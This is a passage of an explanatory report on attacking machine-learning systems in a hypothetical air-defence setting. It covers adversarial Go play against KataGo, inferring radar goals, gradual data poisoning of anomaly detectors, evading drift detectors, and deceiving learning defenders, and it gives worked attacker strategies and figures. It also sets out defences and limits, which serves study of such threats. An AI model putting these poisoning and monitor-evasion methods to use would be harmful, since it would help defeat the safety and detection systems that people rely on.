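| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table still use some version of the ring. Another adversary, not in the table, found a new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones needlessly. That adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

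The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks, and the newly trained adversary in the table hardly ever won once KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against one fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

Every retrained adversary had access to the version it beat. The original adversary, which had trained on an older KataGo, won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 version. Similarly, if the neighbour has stolen an old copy of the air-defence aid, a trick it found using that copy may fail against a new release. The neighbour could still recover if, like the Go expert, it understood why the trick worked and could vary it.

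### Working out what a radar wants

The neighbour has so far learned only whether the defenders reacted. A radar reveals more, because it has to transmit to track an aircraft, and the aircraft can pick up the signal. "Cognitive" radars adapt their transmissions to the target, for instance by changing the waveform or looking at a fast-moving aircraft more often.

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) considers a target that observes the emissions of an enemy radar tracking it. The target varies its manoeuvres and records how the radar responds. It then tests whether the responses are consistent with a radar making the best use of limited resources to pursue a fixed goal. If they are, the target can estimate that goal. Knowing this goal, it can predict where the radar will look next, and perhaps keep it busy elsewhere.

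The test comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys apples when pears would have cost less, and on another day buys pears when apples would have cost less. No fixed taste explains both choices, because each day the shopper could have afforded the fruit they chose on the other day but turned it down.

For a radar, the "prices" are the effort it takes to track each target well, and they are higher for an aircraft that manoeuvres hard. In an invented example, a radar has 12 units of effort to divide between aircraft A and B. On Monday A manoeuvres hard, so each unit of tracking quality takes 2 units of effort for A and 1 for B. On Tuesday B manoeuvres hard instead, so it takes 1 for A and 2 for B.

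- *Consistent.* On Monday the radar buys 3 units of quality on A and 6 on B. On Tuesday it buys 6 on A and 3 on B. Each choice costs 12, and each would have cost 15 on the other day. The radar never turned down a choice that it could have afforded, so a fixed goal can explain its behaviour.
- *Inconsistent.* On Monday the radar buys 5 units on A and 2 on B, again for 12. It could have had 2 on A and 5 on B for 9, so it must prefer the first choice. On Tuesday it buys 2 on A and 5 on B for 12, although 5 on A and 2 on B would have cost only 9. It now seems to prefer the second choice, and no fixed goal fits both days.

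With more than two observations, the test must also rule out longer cycles, in which the radar's choices rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Afriat's theorem, from the 1960s, turns this test into a set of inequalities. If they have a solution, some goal explains all the observations, and the target can use the solution to construct one. Usually many goals fit, so the target learns a range of possibilities rather than the radar's actual program.

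The method assumes that the radar's goal stays the same throughout and that better tracking is always worth having. The target must also know the prices and the form of the radar's limit, and be able to measure the radar's response. Because measurements are never perfect, Krishnamurthy and colleagues add a statistical test for cases where either side observes the other through noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) later relaxes some of the other assumptions, covering more complicated limits and groups of radars that coordinate their responses.

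The hardest requirement to meet may be that the goal doesn't depend on the prices. The radar in the inconsistent example put most of its effort into whichever aircraft was manoeuvring hard. A designer might well want that rule, since hard manoeuvres can be a sign of an attack, but the radar would fail the test. A radar that chooses almost at random may pass if there are only a few observations.

According to *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020), classical inverse reinforcement learning, another way to infer goals from behaviour, requires the observer to know how each of the system's actions changes what happens next. Revealed preference doesn't require this knowledge, and it can also show that a system has no consistent goal. But it works only if the observer can measure the system's response. The air-defence aid's software transmits nothing, so the neighbour could learn about the radar that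 feeds it and still know little about how the software scores a track.

### Why attacks that work on a computer fail in the field

These results come mostly from mathematics, image collections and games. In a 2022 RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how such attacks might fare in a military operation. They imagined one side trying to hide a valuable object from the AI of an opponent who searches for it with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. The researchers concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

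The first test measured how much Red needs to know about Blue's model, which correctly identified 73 per cent of a set of small everyday images before any attack. When Red knew everything about the model, its attacks cut this to 8 per cent. When Red had neither the training data nor the design, it built its own model from its own data, guessed the design wrongly, and still cut Blue's accuracy to 18 per cent. Red could alter every pixel in this test, and its images came from the same collection as Blue's, which probably made guessing easier.

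The attacks mostly failed once the team took them outdoors. The team designed patterns with full knowledge of Blue's models, printed them, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. On a computer, such patterns had cut detection to almost zero. On the Jeep, they disrupted how the software located the vehicle, but only when the drone flew below about 100 feet. Red cannot choose the height or angle from which Blue films, and the team estimated that hiding something from a distant aircraft would take a pattern at least the size of a football field. Even if a pattern worked in 99 per cent of video frames, Blue would spot the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average.

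Simple tricks often worked as well as sophisticated attacks, or better. Small metal reflectors on vehicles cut the radar software's score from 57 to 32 on a standard accuracy measure. The score recovered to 56 after the team retrained the software on examples with reflectors. Software that recognised speakers was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings. A sophisticated attack reduced this to 70 per cent, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent.

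In RAND's Jeep experiment, Red knew Blue's models completely, and in the image test, Red's knowledge ranged from complete to none. But Red never probed Blue's models to see how they responded. When it lacked access, it built a substitute without querying the target. The study also left out decoys and attacks through Blue's computer networks.

This limits what we can infer from it about probing, but the Jeep experiment is still relevant because Red already had full knowledge of Blue's model, which is the most that probing could provide. The patterns failed because of distance and viewing angle, which probing would not change.

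Flight profiles avoid most of this difficulty because the neighbour doesn't need to print anything or guess where the camera will be. It can fly a drone at 100 metres, and a radar that detects it will measure roughly that height from any direction. This makes a flight more like a move in Go, where the adversary wins with legal moves alone. The neighbour's main problem is finding a profile that works. Its best chance is probably to search for one on a substitute system at home and confirm the result with a few real flights.

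How well that would work depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real aid. In RAND's image test, attacks designed on a poor substitute did almost as well as those designed on the target. In Go, the adversary's win rate fell from 97 per cent to single digits when it played a program it hadn't trained against. The result against the air-defence aid could fall anywhere between these, and the neighbour would find out only by flying.

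RAND's other main obstacle, multiple sensors, applies fully to flight profiles. If a drone's route gets a low score from the radar software, a camera may still see the drone, or someone listening to its radio link may hear it. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining such sources but warn against a simple majority vote. They cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three types of sensor failed to recognise her correctly. A second sensor also makes the feedback harder for the neighbour to interpret. If a fighter takes off, the neighbour can't tell which sensor detected the drone, so it doesn't know what to change on the next flight.

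## How far can planted data move a learning system's threshold?

An adversary that supplies all the data can move a simple learning detector as far as it likes. If harmless data keep arriving too, they pull the detector back, and it stops moving once the two pulls balance. An adversary that supplies 5 per cent of the data can therefore shift the detector by about 5 per cent of the detector's tolerance. Kloft and Laskov proved both results for a detector simple enough to analyse by hand. Other detectors were easier to move in some experiments and harder in others.

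### A detector that follows the average

The detector stores the average of past observations, its centre *c*, and flags any new observation more than a fixed distance *r* from *c*. It treats all other observations as normal and uses them to update the average. Engineers have used such detectors to find break-ins on computer networks and to analyse vibration in jet engines.

An observation can have many features, but height alone is enough to show how the attack works. Suppose the air-defence aid has a second detector, which learns how high aircraft normally fly when they cross the border. The average is 3,000 metres and *r* is 1,000 metres, so the detector flags anything below 2,000 metres or above 4,000. The neighbour wants a missile to cross at 100 metres without being flagged. To do that, it has to lower the average to 1,100 metres, a shift of 1.9*r*.

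The detector has a memory of 1,000 crossings. Under the simplest update rule that Kloft and Laskov consider, a crossing at height *x* moves the average by a thousandth of the gap between them:

new *c* = *c* + (*x* − *c*) / 1,000

A drone at 2,500 metres lowers the average by 0.5 metres, and one at 2,000 metres lowers it by 1 metre. A drone at 1,900 metres would lower it by 1.1 metres, but the detector flags and discards that observation, so the average doesn't change. The neighbour should therefore fly its drone at the lowest height the detector accepts, or slightly above it for safety.

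When the detector uses many features, the best place to plant a point is where the boundary meets a straight line from the centre to the planned attack. The detector learns nothing from a point further out, a point further in moves the centre less, and a point off to one side moves it partly sideways instead of towards the attack.

After the first drone, the average is 2,999 metres and the lower boundary is 1,999, so the next drone can fly a metre lower. The neighbour keeps lowering the flights as the boundary falls. No flight is abnormal by that day's standard, although the last ones would have set off an alarm at the start.

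### When the adversary supplies all the data

If nobody else crosses the border, each drone moves the centre by *r*/1,000, so a shift of 2*r* takes 2,000 drones and a shift of 5*r* takes 5,000. This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's theorem for a fixed-size memory, in which the shift after *i* planted points is *i*/*n* radii, where *n* is the size of the memory.

A detector that remembers everything is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If it starts with 1,000 harmless observations, the *k*th planted point moves the centre by *r*/(1,000 + *k*). These steps add up to about *r* × ln(1 + *i*/1,000) after *i* points. Solving for *i* gives the number of points needed for a shift of *D* radii:

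*i* = 1,000 × (e^*D* − 1)

A shift of 2*r* takes at least 6,389 points, and a shift of 5*r* takes at least 147,413. Nelson and Joseph discovered this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later proved it in a different way. The figures are minimums because their theorem sets an upper limit on the shift that a given number of points can cause.

Unlimited memory also makes the detector slow to follow real changes, which is a serious drawback. If it had recorded a million crossings at 3,000 metres and airlines then moved to 3,500, it would take another million crossings to bring the average up to 3,250. A larger fixed memory is a compromise. With room for 10,000 crossings, every shift takes ten times as many drones.

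Kloft and Laskov also examined which old observation the detector should drop when a new one arrives. Dropping a random one makes no difference on average, and dropping the oldest doesn't stop the attack either. In simulations, dropping the one most similar to the new observation still let the centre move in proportion to the number of planted points, even though this rule keeps the stored observations varied. When the data had 100 features, the centre moved even faster than under the simplest rule.

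### When harmless data keep arriving

Suppose that 5 of every 100 crossings are the neighbour's drones and the other 95 are harmless and still average 3,000 metres. Each drone still lowers the average by a metre, but each harmless crossing raises it by a thousandth of the distance it has fallen. Once the average has fallen by 53 metres, 95 harmless crossings raise it by about 5 metres, which offsets the 5 metres lost to the drones. The lower boundary stops falling near 1,947 metres, and the missile at 100 metres would still set off the alarm.

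The general formula takes one line. Measure everything from the original centre, and let *v* be the adversary's data share. When the drift stops, the average of the incoming data must equal the centre. The planted points lie at *c* + *r* and the harmless ones average zero, so *c* = *v*(*c* + *r*), which gives

*c* = *r* × *v* / (1 − *v*)

The fraction *v*/(1 − *v*) is the number of planted observations for every harmless one. The cap is 0.05*r* if the adversary supplies 5 per cent of the data, and *r* if it supplies 50 per cent. The adversary would have to supply two-thirds of the data to reach 2*r*, and five-sixths to reach 5*r*.

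| Adversary's data share | Detector's memory | Planted points for a shift of 2*r* | Planted points for a shift of 5*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 observations | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 100% | Unlimited | About 6,400 | About 147,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 observations | Out of reach: drift levels off near *r* | Out of reach |
| 5% | 1,000 observations | Out of reach: drift levels off near 0.05*r* | Out of reach |

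Kloft and Laskov's theorem gives the same cap for the expected shift. Individual runs vary around the expected shift, but they vary less as the memory grows. They consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one for unlimited memory, because even an infinite number of planted points can't push the expected shift past the cap.

The detector approaches the cap quickly. If the neighbour flies 5 per cent of crossings, the detector gets 95 per cent of the way to the cap after about 3,150 crossings, about 160 of them the neighbour's. The neighbour's later flights only hold the average in place. A larger memory would slow this process without changing the cap.

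The formula also shows how much the adversary gains by working gradually. If it planted all its points at the original boundary and the defenders retrained once, the centre would move by *v* × *r*. If it followed the boundary over many updates, the centre would move by *v*/(1 − *v*) × *r*. With a 5 per cent share, working gradually moves the centre 53 metres instead of 50. At 50 per cent the shift doubles from 500 metres to 1,000, and at 75 per cent it goes from 750 to 3,000. An adversary with a small share gains little distance this way, but may still prefer to work gradually because that is harder to notice.

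### The false-alarm limit

The cap assumes that the detector keeps accepting harmless data, which may stop being true during the attack. When the average falls, the upper boundary falls with it. After the average has dropped 53 metres, the detector flags an airliner crossing at 3,980 metres and doesn't learn from it. Crossings like this one were pulling the average up the most. If the detector rejects enough of them, the planted drones make up a growing share of the data it learns from, and the average can fall further.

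At a share of 5 per cent this may not matter much, depending on how many aircraft fly near the upper boundary. At 50 per cent the cap of *r* is no longer realistic. The average would fall to 2,000 metres and the detector would flag everything above 3,000 metres, about half of all harmless traffic if heights are spread evenly around the old average.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit. If the detector flags more than a fraction α of harmless observations, the defenders restore a safe earlier version and the attack has failed. The cap then becomes

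*r* × (*v* + α(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α))

With *v* at 5 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, this is 0.058*r*, hardly more than before. If the defenders accept 10 per cent false alarms, it rises to 0.17*r*, and at 50 per cent to 1.1*r*. The proof also assumes that harmless data are spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, so that restoring the old version doesn't itself help the adversary.

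To apply the limit, somebody has to know which flagged observations were harmless. A crew that has stopped looking into its alerts can't tell whether the rate has risen from 0.5 to 10 per cent. If an officer responded to the extra alerts by widening *r*, the neighbour would gain even more.

### Experiments on network traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on ten days of requests to web servers at a German research institute, along with 20 types of real attack. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. For the first test, they trained a detector on 250 harmless requests, then gave the attacker full control of the data that followed. The attacker had to overwrite between 2 and 35 per cent of the training points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, before the detector accepted the attack.

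This seems alarmingly easy because the attacks were already close to normal traffic. In a related test with 1,000 training requests, typical attacks of each type lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. In the height example, that is like wanting to cross at 1,820 to 1,940 metres, whereas the neighbour wants to cross at 100 metres.

The attacker also had trouble making the ideal planted points, because a request has to be a valid string of bytes and there may be no valid string that matches the ideal point. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of ordinary requests, and suggested hiding the result in a part of the message that the server ignores. The centre moved about half as fast as the simplest rule predicts. A neighbour with drones has similar trouble, because no aircraft can produce every combination of height, speed and radar reflection.

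When harmless requests kept arriving, the attacker needed to supply a substantial share of the traffic. According to the formula, this share ranged from 5.5 per cent for the easiest of the 20 types of attack to 15.2 per cent for the hardest. Kloft and Laskov simulated these two. The easiest failed at 4.5 per cent and succeeded at 6, while the hardest failed at 14 and succeeded at 16. On a busy website, generating 15 per cent of the traffic would take considerable resources.

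Detectors that learn something other than an average can be much easier to move. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on a detector for Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how measurements vary together. It learned the four strongest patterns in a week of traffic and flagged whatever didn't fit them.

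The attacker planned to flood one route through the network with traffic. During the week before, it added junk traffic to that route in an irregular pattern so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of the floods. When the junk increased traffic on the poisoned links by 4 per cent, the detector missed about 8 per cent of the floods, and when it increased traffic by 10 per cent, the detector missed 24 per cent. The most effective method added more junk when the route was already busy, so the attacker needed to know how much traffic was entering the network there.

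Rubinstein and colleagues also tried gradual poisoning. The attacker increased traffic on the route by 5 per cent each week. After three weeks, when traffic would have been about 16 per cent above its original level, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection. A later paper on the same attacks, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that gradual poisoning needed much less junk and made the campaign only moderately longer.

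These percentages measure added traffic, whereas Kloft and Laskov's limit concerns the adversary's share of the data. An extra 10 per cent of traffic can slightly alter half or more of the week's measurements, a case that the cap for averages does not cover. Principal component analysis is also unusually sensitive to large swings because it works with squared deviations, so a swing twice as large counts four times as much. An adversary that can't supply much data may therefore do better against a system that learns how much measurements vary than against one that learns their average.

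### The water plant

A neural network that models a physical process proved harder to move, at least at first. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked a detector trained on data from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to do this well for normal readings, so a large error suggests something is wrong.

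The attacker wanted to falsify a sensor, for example by reporting that a tank was nearly empty so that the plant would overfill it. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained. But the detector retrained only on data that had raised no alert, so the attacker had to change the readings in small steps. The attacker also had to avoid making the detector raise alerts on normal data.

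None of the ten attacks that Kravchik and Shabtai selected worked at full size. Four succeeded after the researchers reduced the false readings to between 34 and 70 per cent of their original size. Three of these four failed once the detector also monitored two related sensors, and the fourth failed when the researchers halved the alert threshold.

The physics of the plant explains much of this. If water flows into a tank, the level has to rise, and a detector that has learned this relationship won't easily accept a level that contradicts the flow. Planted data can weaken the learned relationship, but the detector then makes larger errors on genuine readings and begins to raise false alarms. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the small size of the network also helped, because it made it hard to change one response without disturbing others.

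A year later, however, the same two researchers and Biggio, a specialist in attacks on machine learning, found that most of the seven attacks succeeded (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*). The simpler of their two poisoning methods moves the readings step by step towards the planned attack. It worked for all seven attacks when the detector processed two consecutive readings at a time, and for six when it processed 10, 20 or 30. Given unlimited time, the attacker could get the detector to accept almost any target within the network's output range.

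The earlier result could still be right, because the second study used a different set-up. The first study used false readings recorded during real attacks on the plant, and some of them went far beyond the normal range. For the second, Kravchik and colleagues recreated the attacks by distorting normal recordings, and no false reading differed from the true one by more than the width of the normal range. They also used a different final layer in the network. Smaller attacks are easier to hide, so the change in attack size may account for much of the difference in results.

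The later attacks still needed a lot of data. In many tests on artificial signals, the planted data were several times larger than the original training set. Real campaigns of that length might fail because the plant itself changes or an operator notices. Running two detectors side by side, one for short sequences and one for longer ones, also made attacks much harder. One artificial attack needed eight planted samples against one detector and five against the other, but 62 against both together.

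All these experiments used recorded or artificial data, which stay the same whatever the attacker does. In a real plant, if a false reading makes a controller open a valve, the flow changes and other sensors record it. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, added a simulated chemical plant for this reason. They expected its reactions to make the poisoned data easier to detect and less effective, and they report that the simulation highlighted how hard such systems are to poison. Similarly, if the neighbour's drones come lower every month, the defenders of a border might move a radar or start patrols, and the detector would then be learning from different data.

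### Steering the model

Gradual poisoning is what engineers call a control problem. The adversary estimates the model's state and chooses what data to add to move it towards a target, much as a thermostat measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heat. In the height example, the state is the average, the input is the height of the next drone, and the update rule describes how each new height changes the average. The neighbour may also try to limit the number of flights and the risk of discovery.

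The neighbour doesn't have to plan ahead against the simple detector if it supplies all the data. Kloft and Laskov showed that the best next move, a point at the boundary, is also the best for the whole campaign. Planning becomes useful when flights are scarce, because each flight's influence on the detector fades. If the detector has a memory of 1,000 crossings, a flight loses 63 per cent of its influence after another 1,000 crossings and 95 per cent after 3,000.

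If the neighbour can make only 50 flights, it could spread them over 3,000 crossings, which would leave the average about 16 metres lower at the end. Flying all 50 just before the attack would lower the average by 50 metres, but 50 drones in a row would be easy to notice. The best schedule depends on how much the neighbour fears discovery and how accurately it knows when it will attack.

Wang and Chaudhuri's *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) makes a related distinction between two kinds of attacker. One cares only about the final model, like a neighbour preparing a single strike. The other cares about the model's decisions throughout, like a smuggler who sends a drone across every week.

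The attacker usually can't predict what other data will arrive. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Zhang, Zhu and Lessard treated this as a control problem under uncertainty. Their attacker watches the data stream and can alter the current data point, but doesn't know the ones that follow. One of their methods is model predictive control, in which the attacker plans several steps ahead using its best guess about the future, takes only the first step, and then plans again with whatever it has learned. The neighbour could do the same with drones, although it can only add crossings, not alter anyone else's.

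A defender who sees a weak attack do little harm can't assume that a slightly stronger one would do only slightly more harm. In *Attacks on Online Learners: a Teacher-Student Analysis* (2023), Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti studied an attacker that changes the labels on incoming data. They proved that the accuracy of simple linear models drops suddenly once the attack passes a critical strength. They also found that an attacker that looks only one step ahead can be very effective, particularly when the model learns from small batches.

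Defenders often use a drift detector, which typically compares recent data with older data, to warn them that incoming data have changed. These detectors can fail too. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2025), Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer constructed data streams that change over time without triggering common drift detectors.

One way to evade a drift detector is to change the data gradually. Suppose the detector compares each month's average aircraft height with the previous month's and warns the crew if it has changed by more than 50 metres. A neighbour with a large enough share of the traffic could lower the average by 40 metres a month, or 480 metres in a year, without triggering a warning. Comparing each month with a fixed reference would catch this in the second month, but it would also trigger a warning every time the airlines changed their routes.

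### From web servers to radars

This attack needs many sorties, which are expensive. Lowering the average height from 3,000 metres to 1,100 takes 1,900 drone flights even if nobody else crosses the border, or about 18 years at two flights a week.

The neighbour also lacks the exact knowledge of the model that Kloft and Laskov assume. It would have to find the boundary by probing, and keep probing as the boundary moves. It could allow for its uncertainty by staying well inside the boundary. If it always flew its drones only 80 per cent of the way from the average to the boundary, a shift of 2*r* would take 2,500 drones instead of 2,000, and every cap would be a fifth lower. Poor knowledge therefore slows this attack without stopping it, but a neighbour that has completely misjudged the average may fly every drone outside the boundary, where the detector would not learn from them.

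The theory also assumes that the detector learns automatically from everything it accepts and from nothing it flags. In many military systems, people would label the data instead. If a crew records a flagged flight as harmless, the adversary no longer has to keep the planted data inside the boundary.

That is how the neighbour moved θ in the earlier invented example with only 2 per cent of the data. A detector that follows the average would have moved by 0.02*r*, but θ depended only on the 100 or so highest-scoring harmless tracks, which the planted flights outnumbered two to one. Kloft and Laskov kept *r* fixed partly for this reason, and they note that if a detector also learned its radius, the radius could be attacked too.

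So the cap depends on the adversary's share of the data used to set the particular value under attack. On the quiet border described earlier, the neighbour's 60 military flights were a tiny part of a log with 120,000 harmless tracks. If one detector averaged the whole log, the cap would be 0.0005*r*, or half a metre in the height example. If another averaged only the 80 examples of hostile behaviour, 60 from the neighbour and 20 flown by the defenders, the cap would be 3*r*. Defenders who want to limit an adversary's data share, or use statistics that a few extreme values can't move, have to do it separately for each value the system learns.

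The results from the water plant are less reassuring for a radar, because the attacker there falsified one sensor and the others contradicted it. A drone flown at 1,500 metres produces a true reading, so radar, cameras and human lookouts will all agree on its altitude. Monitoring more sensors won't reveal a contradiction here, but it does force the neighbour to make its drones resemble the missile in more ways. If the detector also learns speed and heat, slow drones with small engines won't teach it to accept a fast missile with a hot engine.

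A web server's traffic also tends to continue whatever the attacker is planning, but in a crisis airlines may stop flying near the border, which removes the data that held the average in place. Suppose the neighbour has been supplying 5 drones for every 95 harmless crossings, and nine-tenths of the harmless traffic stops. The neighbour's share of the data rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent with no extra drone flights, and the cap rises from 53 metres to 526. If all the harmless traffic stops, there is no cap, and the detector learns only from the neighbour's drones.

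## Can harmless repetition teach a system, or its operators, to ignore a real attack?

Harmless repetition can teach a system or its crew to ignore a real attack if they judge each new incursion by how the earlier ones ended. To move the height detector's boundary, the neighbour had to plant data near it. Here it can fly the same mission every time. Each flight is harmless, and the defenders' log of it is accurate. The neighbour hides only what it plans to do on a later flight.

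### How many harmless flights it takes

Suppose that sending up a fighter is a loss of 1 for the defenders and a missed attack is a loss of 20. If an incursion has a probability *p* of being an attack, ignoring it means an average loss of 20*p*. Responding always means a loss of 1, assuming it stops any attack. Responding is therefore better when *p* is above 5 per cent.

The defenders estimate *p* from their record, in which 10 of 100 incursions were attacks, so they respond to every incursion. The neighbour then sends only harmless flights. After *n* of them, the estimate is 10/(100 + *n*), which falls below 5 per cent at the 101st flight. At two flights a week, this takes about a year.

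The estimate falls faster if the defenders drop older incursions from the record or give them less weight. If they count only the latest 100, six of the ten attacks have to drop out before the estimate falls below 5 per cent. If the attacks were evenly spread, one in every ten incursions, this takes between 51 and 60 harmless flights, depending on where in each group of ten the attack came. If each new incursion instead reduces the weight of the older record by 1 per cent, it takes 69 harmless flights.

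The number of harmless flights needed also depends on how much the defenders would lose from a missed attack. If that loss is 200 instead of 20, they should respond whenever *p* is above 0.5 per cent. With the full record, the neighbour would then need 1,901 harmless flights, which would take about 18 years at the same pace.

A trained model can make the same calculation. Developers often want scores that match real frequencies, so that about 10 per cent of the tracks scored 0.10 turn out to be attacks. If an attack and a harmless incursion look the same on radar, such a model has to give them the same score, which is the share of attacks among similar tracks in its training data. Retraining it after the 101 harmless flights would lower that score from 0.10 to just under 0.05, which would still be an accurate description of the past.

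The neighbour chooses which flight will be the attack and can wait until the defenders have relaxed, so it is a mistake to treat the next incursion as a random draw from the same mix as the earlier ones. That assumption may be reasonable when the incursions come from lost private pilots.

The adversary can do this more than once. The first missed attack raises the estimate to 11 in 202, or 5.4 per cent, so the defenders start responding again. Only 19 more harmless flights bring it back below 5 per cent. From then on, every 20 incursions lead to 19 pointless responses and one missed attack, for a total loss of 39. The loss would have been only 20 if the defenders had always responded or never responded.

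### What a better learner would concede

Game theorists use such fixed policies as a benchmark. A learner has "no regret" if, in the long run, its average loss is no higher than that of the best single action chosen with hindsight. The counting rule fails this test because its average loss is 1.95 per incursion, while either fixed policy would average 1. Some algorithms pass, including multiplicative weights, which picks actions at random but gives a higher probability to those with a better record.

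Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a player who knows its opponent is a no-regret learner can get at least the Stackelberg value per round, or very nearly, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The Stackelberg value is the most the player could get per round by announcing its mix of actions in advance and letting the opponent choose the best reply.

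They also proved that the player cannot get more than this in the long run if the learner has only two actions. The same limit applies if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

The limit applies to the air-defence crew because it has only two actions, respond and ignore, but the neighbour can still gain a lot. Suppose the neighbour only cares about getting attacks through. If it announced that just under 5 per cent of its incursions would be attacks, the defenders would do best to ignore every incursion, and almost one in 20 would be a successful attack. Against a no-regret learner, the neighbour can achieve that rate without announcing anything. For each attack it ignores, the learner does at least avoid about 19 pointless responses.

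The guarantee also concerns average performance over many rounds, so it doesn't rule out missing the one surprise attack a neighbour is planning. For 1,000 incursions, the standard bound for multiplicative weights allows a total loss about 370 units above that of the best fixed policy, equivalent to more than 18 missed attacks.

With three actions, even some no-regret learners can do worse than the Stackelberg value suggests. Deng and colleagues showed this for "mean-based" learners, which almost always choose the action with the best total record. Multiplicative weights is one of these. In their example, the learner chooses between Left, Middle and Right. The other player makes one move for the first half of the game and a different one for the second. Over 1,000 rounds, each of the learner's actions would have earned roughly these totals:

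| Learner's action | After 500 rounds | After 750 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Just above 0 | −250 | −500 |
| Middle | −500 | −250 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left in the first half and Right in the second. Middle is the best reply throughout the second half, earning 1 point per round, but it lost so much in the first half that its total catches up only at the end. The other player earns 2 points per round in the second half, an average of 1 over the whole game, although the Stackelberg value is 0. The pay-offs don't correspond to any obvious air-defence problem, but an alert posture that performed badly through a long quiet period could likewise be passed over even after it became the best choice.

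Learners with no *swap* regret resist this. Such a learner checks its record separately for each action. It would find that Middle would have done better in the rounds where it played Right, and switch. Deng and colleagues proved that no opponent can get more than the Stackelberg value from such a learner in the long run. A known method converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

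Later work examined how hard it is to plan such a campaign. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) asked whether an efficient algorithm could find the best plan against a mean-based learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that no efficient algorithm can do so in general, even if the planner knows the learner's rule exactly and settles for a nearly optimal plan. Their proof assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

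This would not protect the crew, because the proof uses games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also found that planning is easy when one side's gain is the other's loss, because the planner can make the best reply to the learner's current strategy.

An opponent may have more trouble with several learners at once than with one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player facing two no-regret learners gets less than the Stackelberg value. If a radar crew and a fighter squadron each learned from the neighbour's flights, the neighbour couldn't assume that a plan that worked against one would work against both.

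### Imitating a different enemy

Defenders may also try to learn what an attacker wants. In a security game, the defender spreads a few guards over many targets, and the attacker observes how often each target has a guard before choosing where to strike. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service have used scheduling software based on this model. A defender who doesn't know how much the attacker values each target can try several guard schedules and see where the attacker strikes.

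Gan, Guo and colleagues showed in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) that an attacker can mislead a defender who is learning its preferences by imitating an attacker with different ones. In their example, one guard protects targets A and B, which matter equally to the defender. A is worth 3 to the attacker and B is worth 1. A defender who knows this keeps the guard at A three-quarters of the time, so an attack on A succeeds one time in four and gains the attacker 0.75 on average. If the attacker behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to split the guard's time equally. An attack on A then succeeds half the time and gains the attacker 1.5 on average.

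Gan and colleagues proved that the attacker can always do best by steering the defender to its "maximin" plan, the one that limits the defender's loss against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have worked out that plan without observing any attacks, so it has learned nothing useful. Nguyen and Xu reached the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019). In one of their examples, the defender would guard a target a third of the time against an honest attacker, but imitation leads it to leave that target unguarded.

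They also found that an attacker gains nothing by imitating anyone if its aims are exactly opposed to the defender's. A neighbour that wants to do as much damage as possible might therefore have no reason to pretend, but one that wants a particular radar station might have a reason. The maximin result is specific to security games, but *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) raises the same concern about Stackelberg games in general.

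The defender can counter this by deviating slightly from the plan it has learned. In the example with two targets, it could guard B 49 per cent of the time instead of 50. An attacker who claims to value both targets equally would then have to attack B, which earns about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly. In simulations by Gan and colleagues, the best policy of this kind sometimes recovered almost everything the defender would otherwise have lost. Ignoring the deception caused a large loss only when the attacker could imitate someone directly opposed to the defender; otherwise the loss was very small.

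This countermeasure works only if the attacker keeps up the pretence during the attack itself, as both papers assume. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could gain more by dropping it, but they leave that possibility out because the defender would notice. Being noticed during the attack wouldn't matter to a neighbour preparing one decisive strike.

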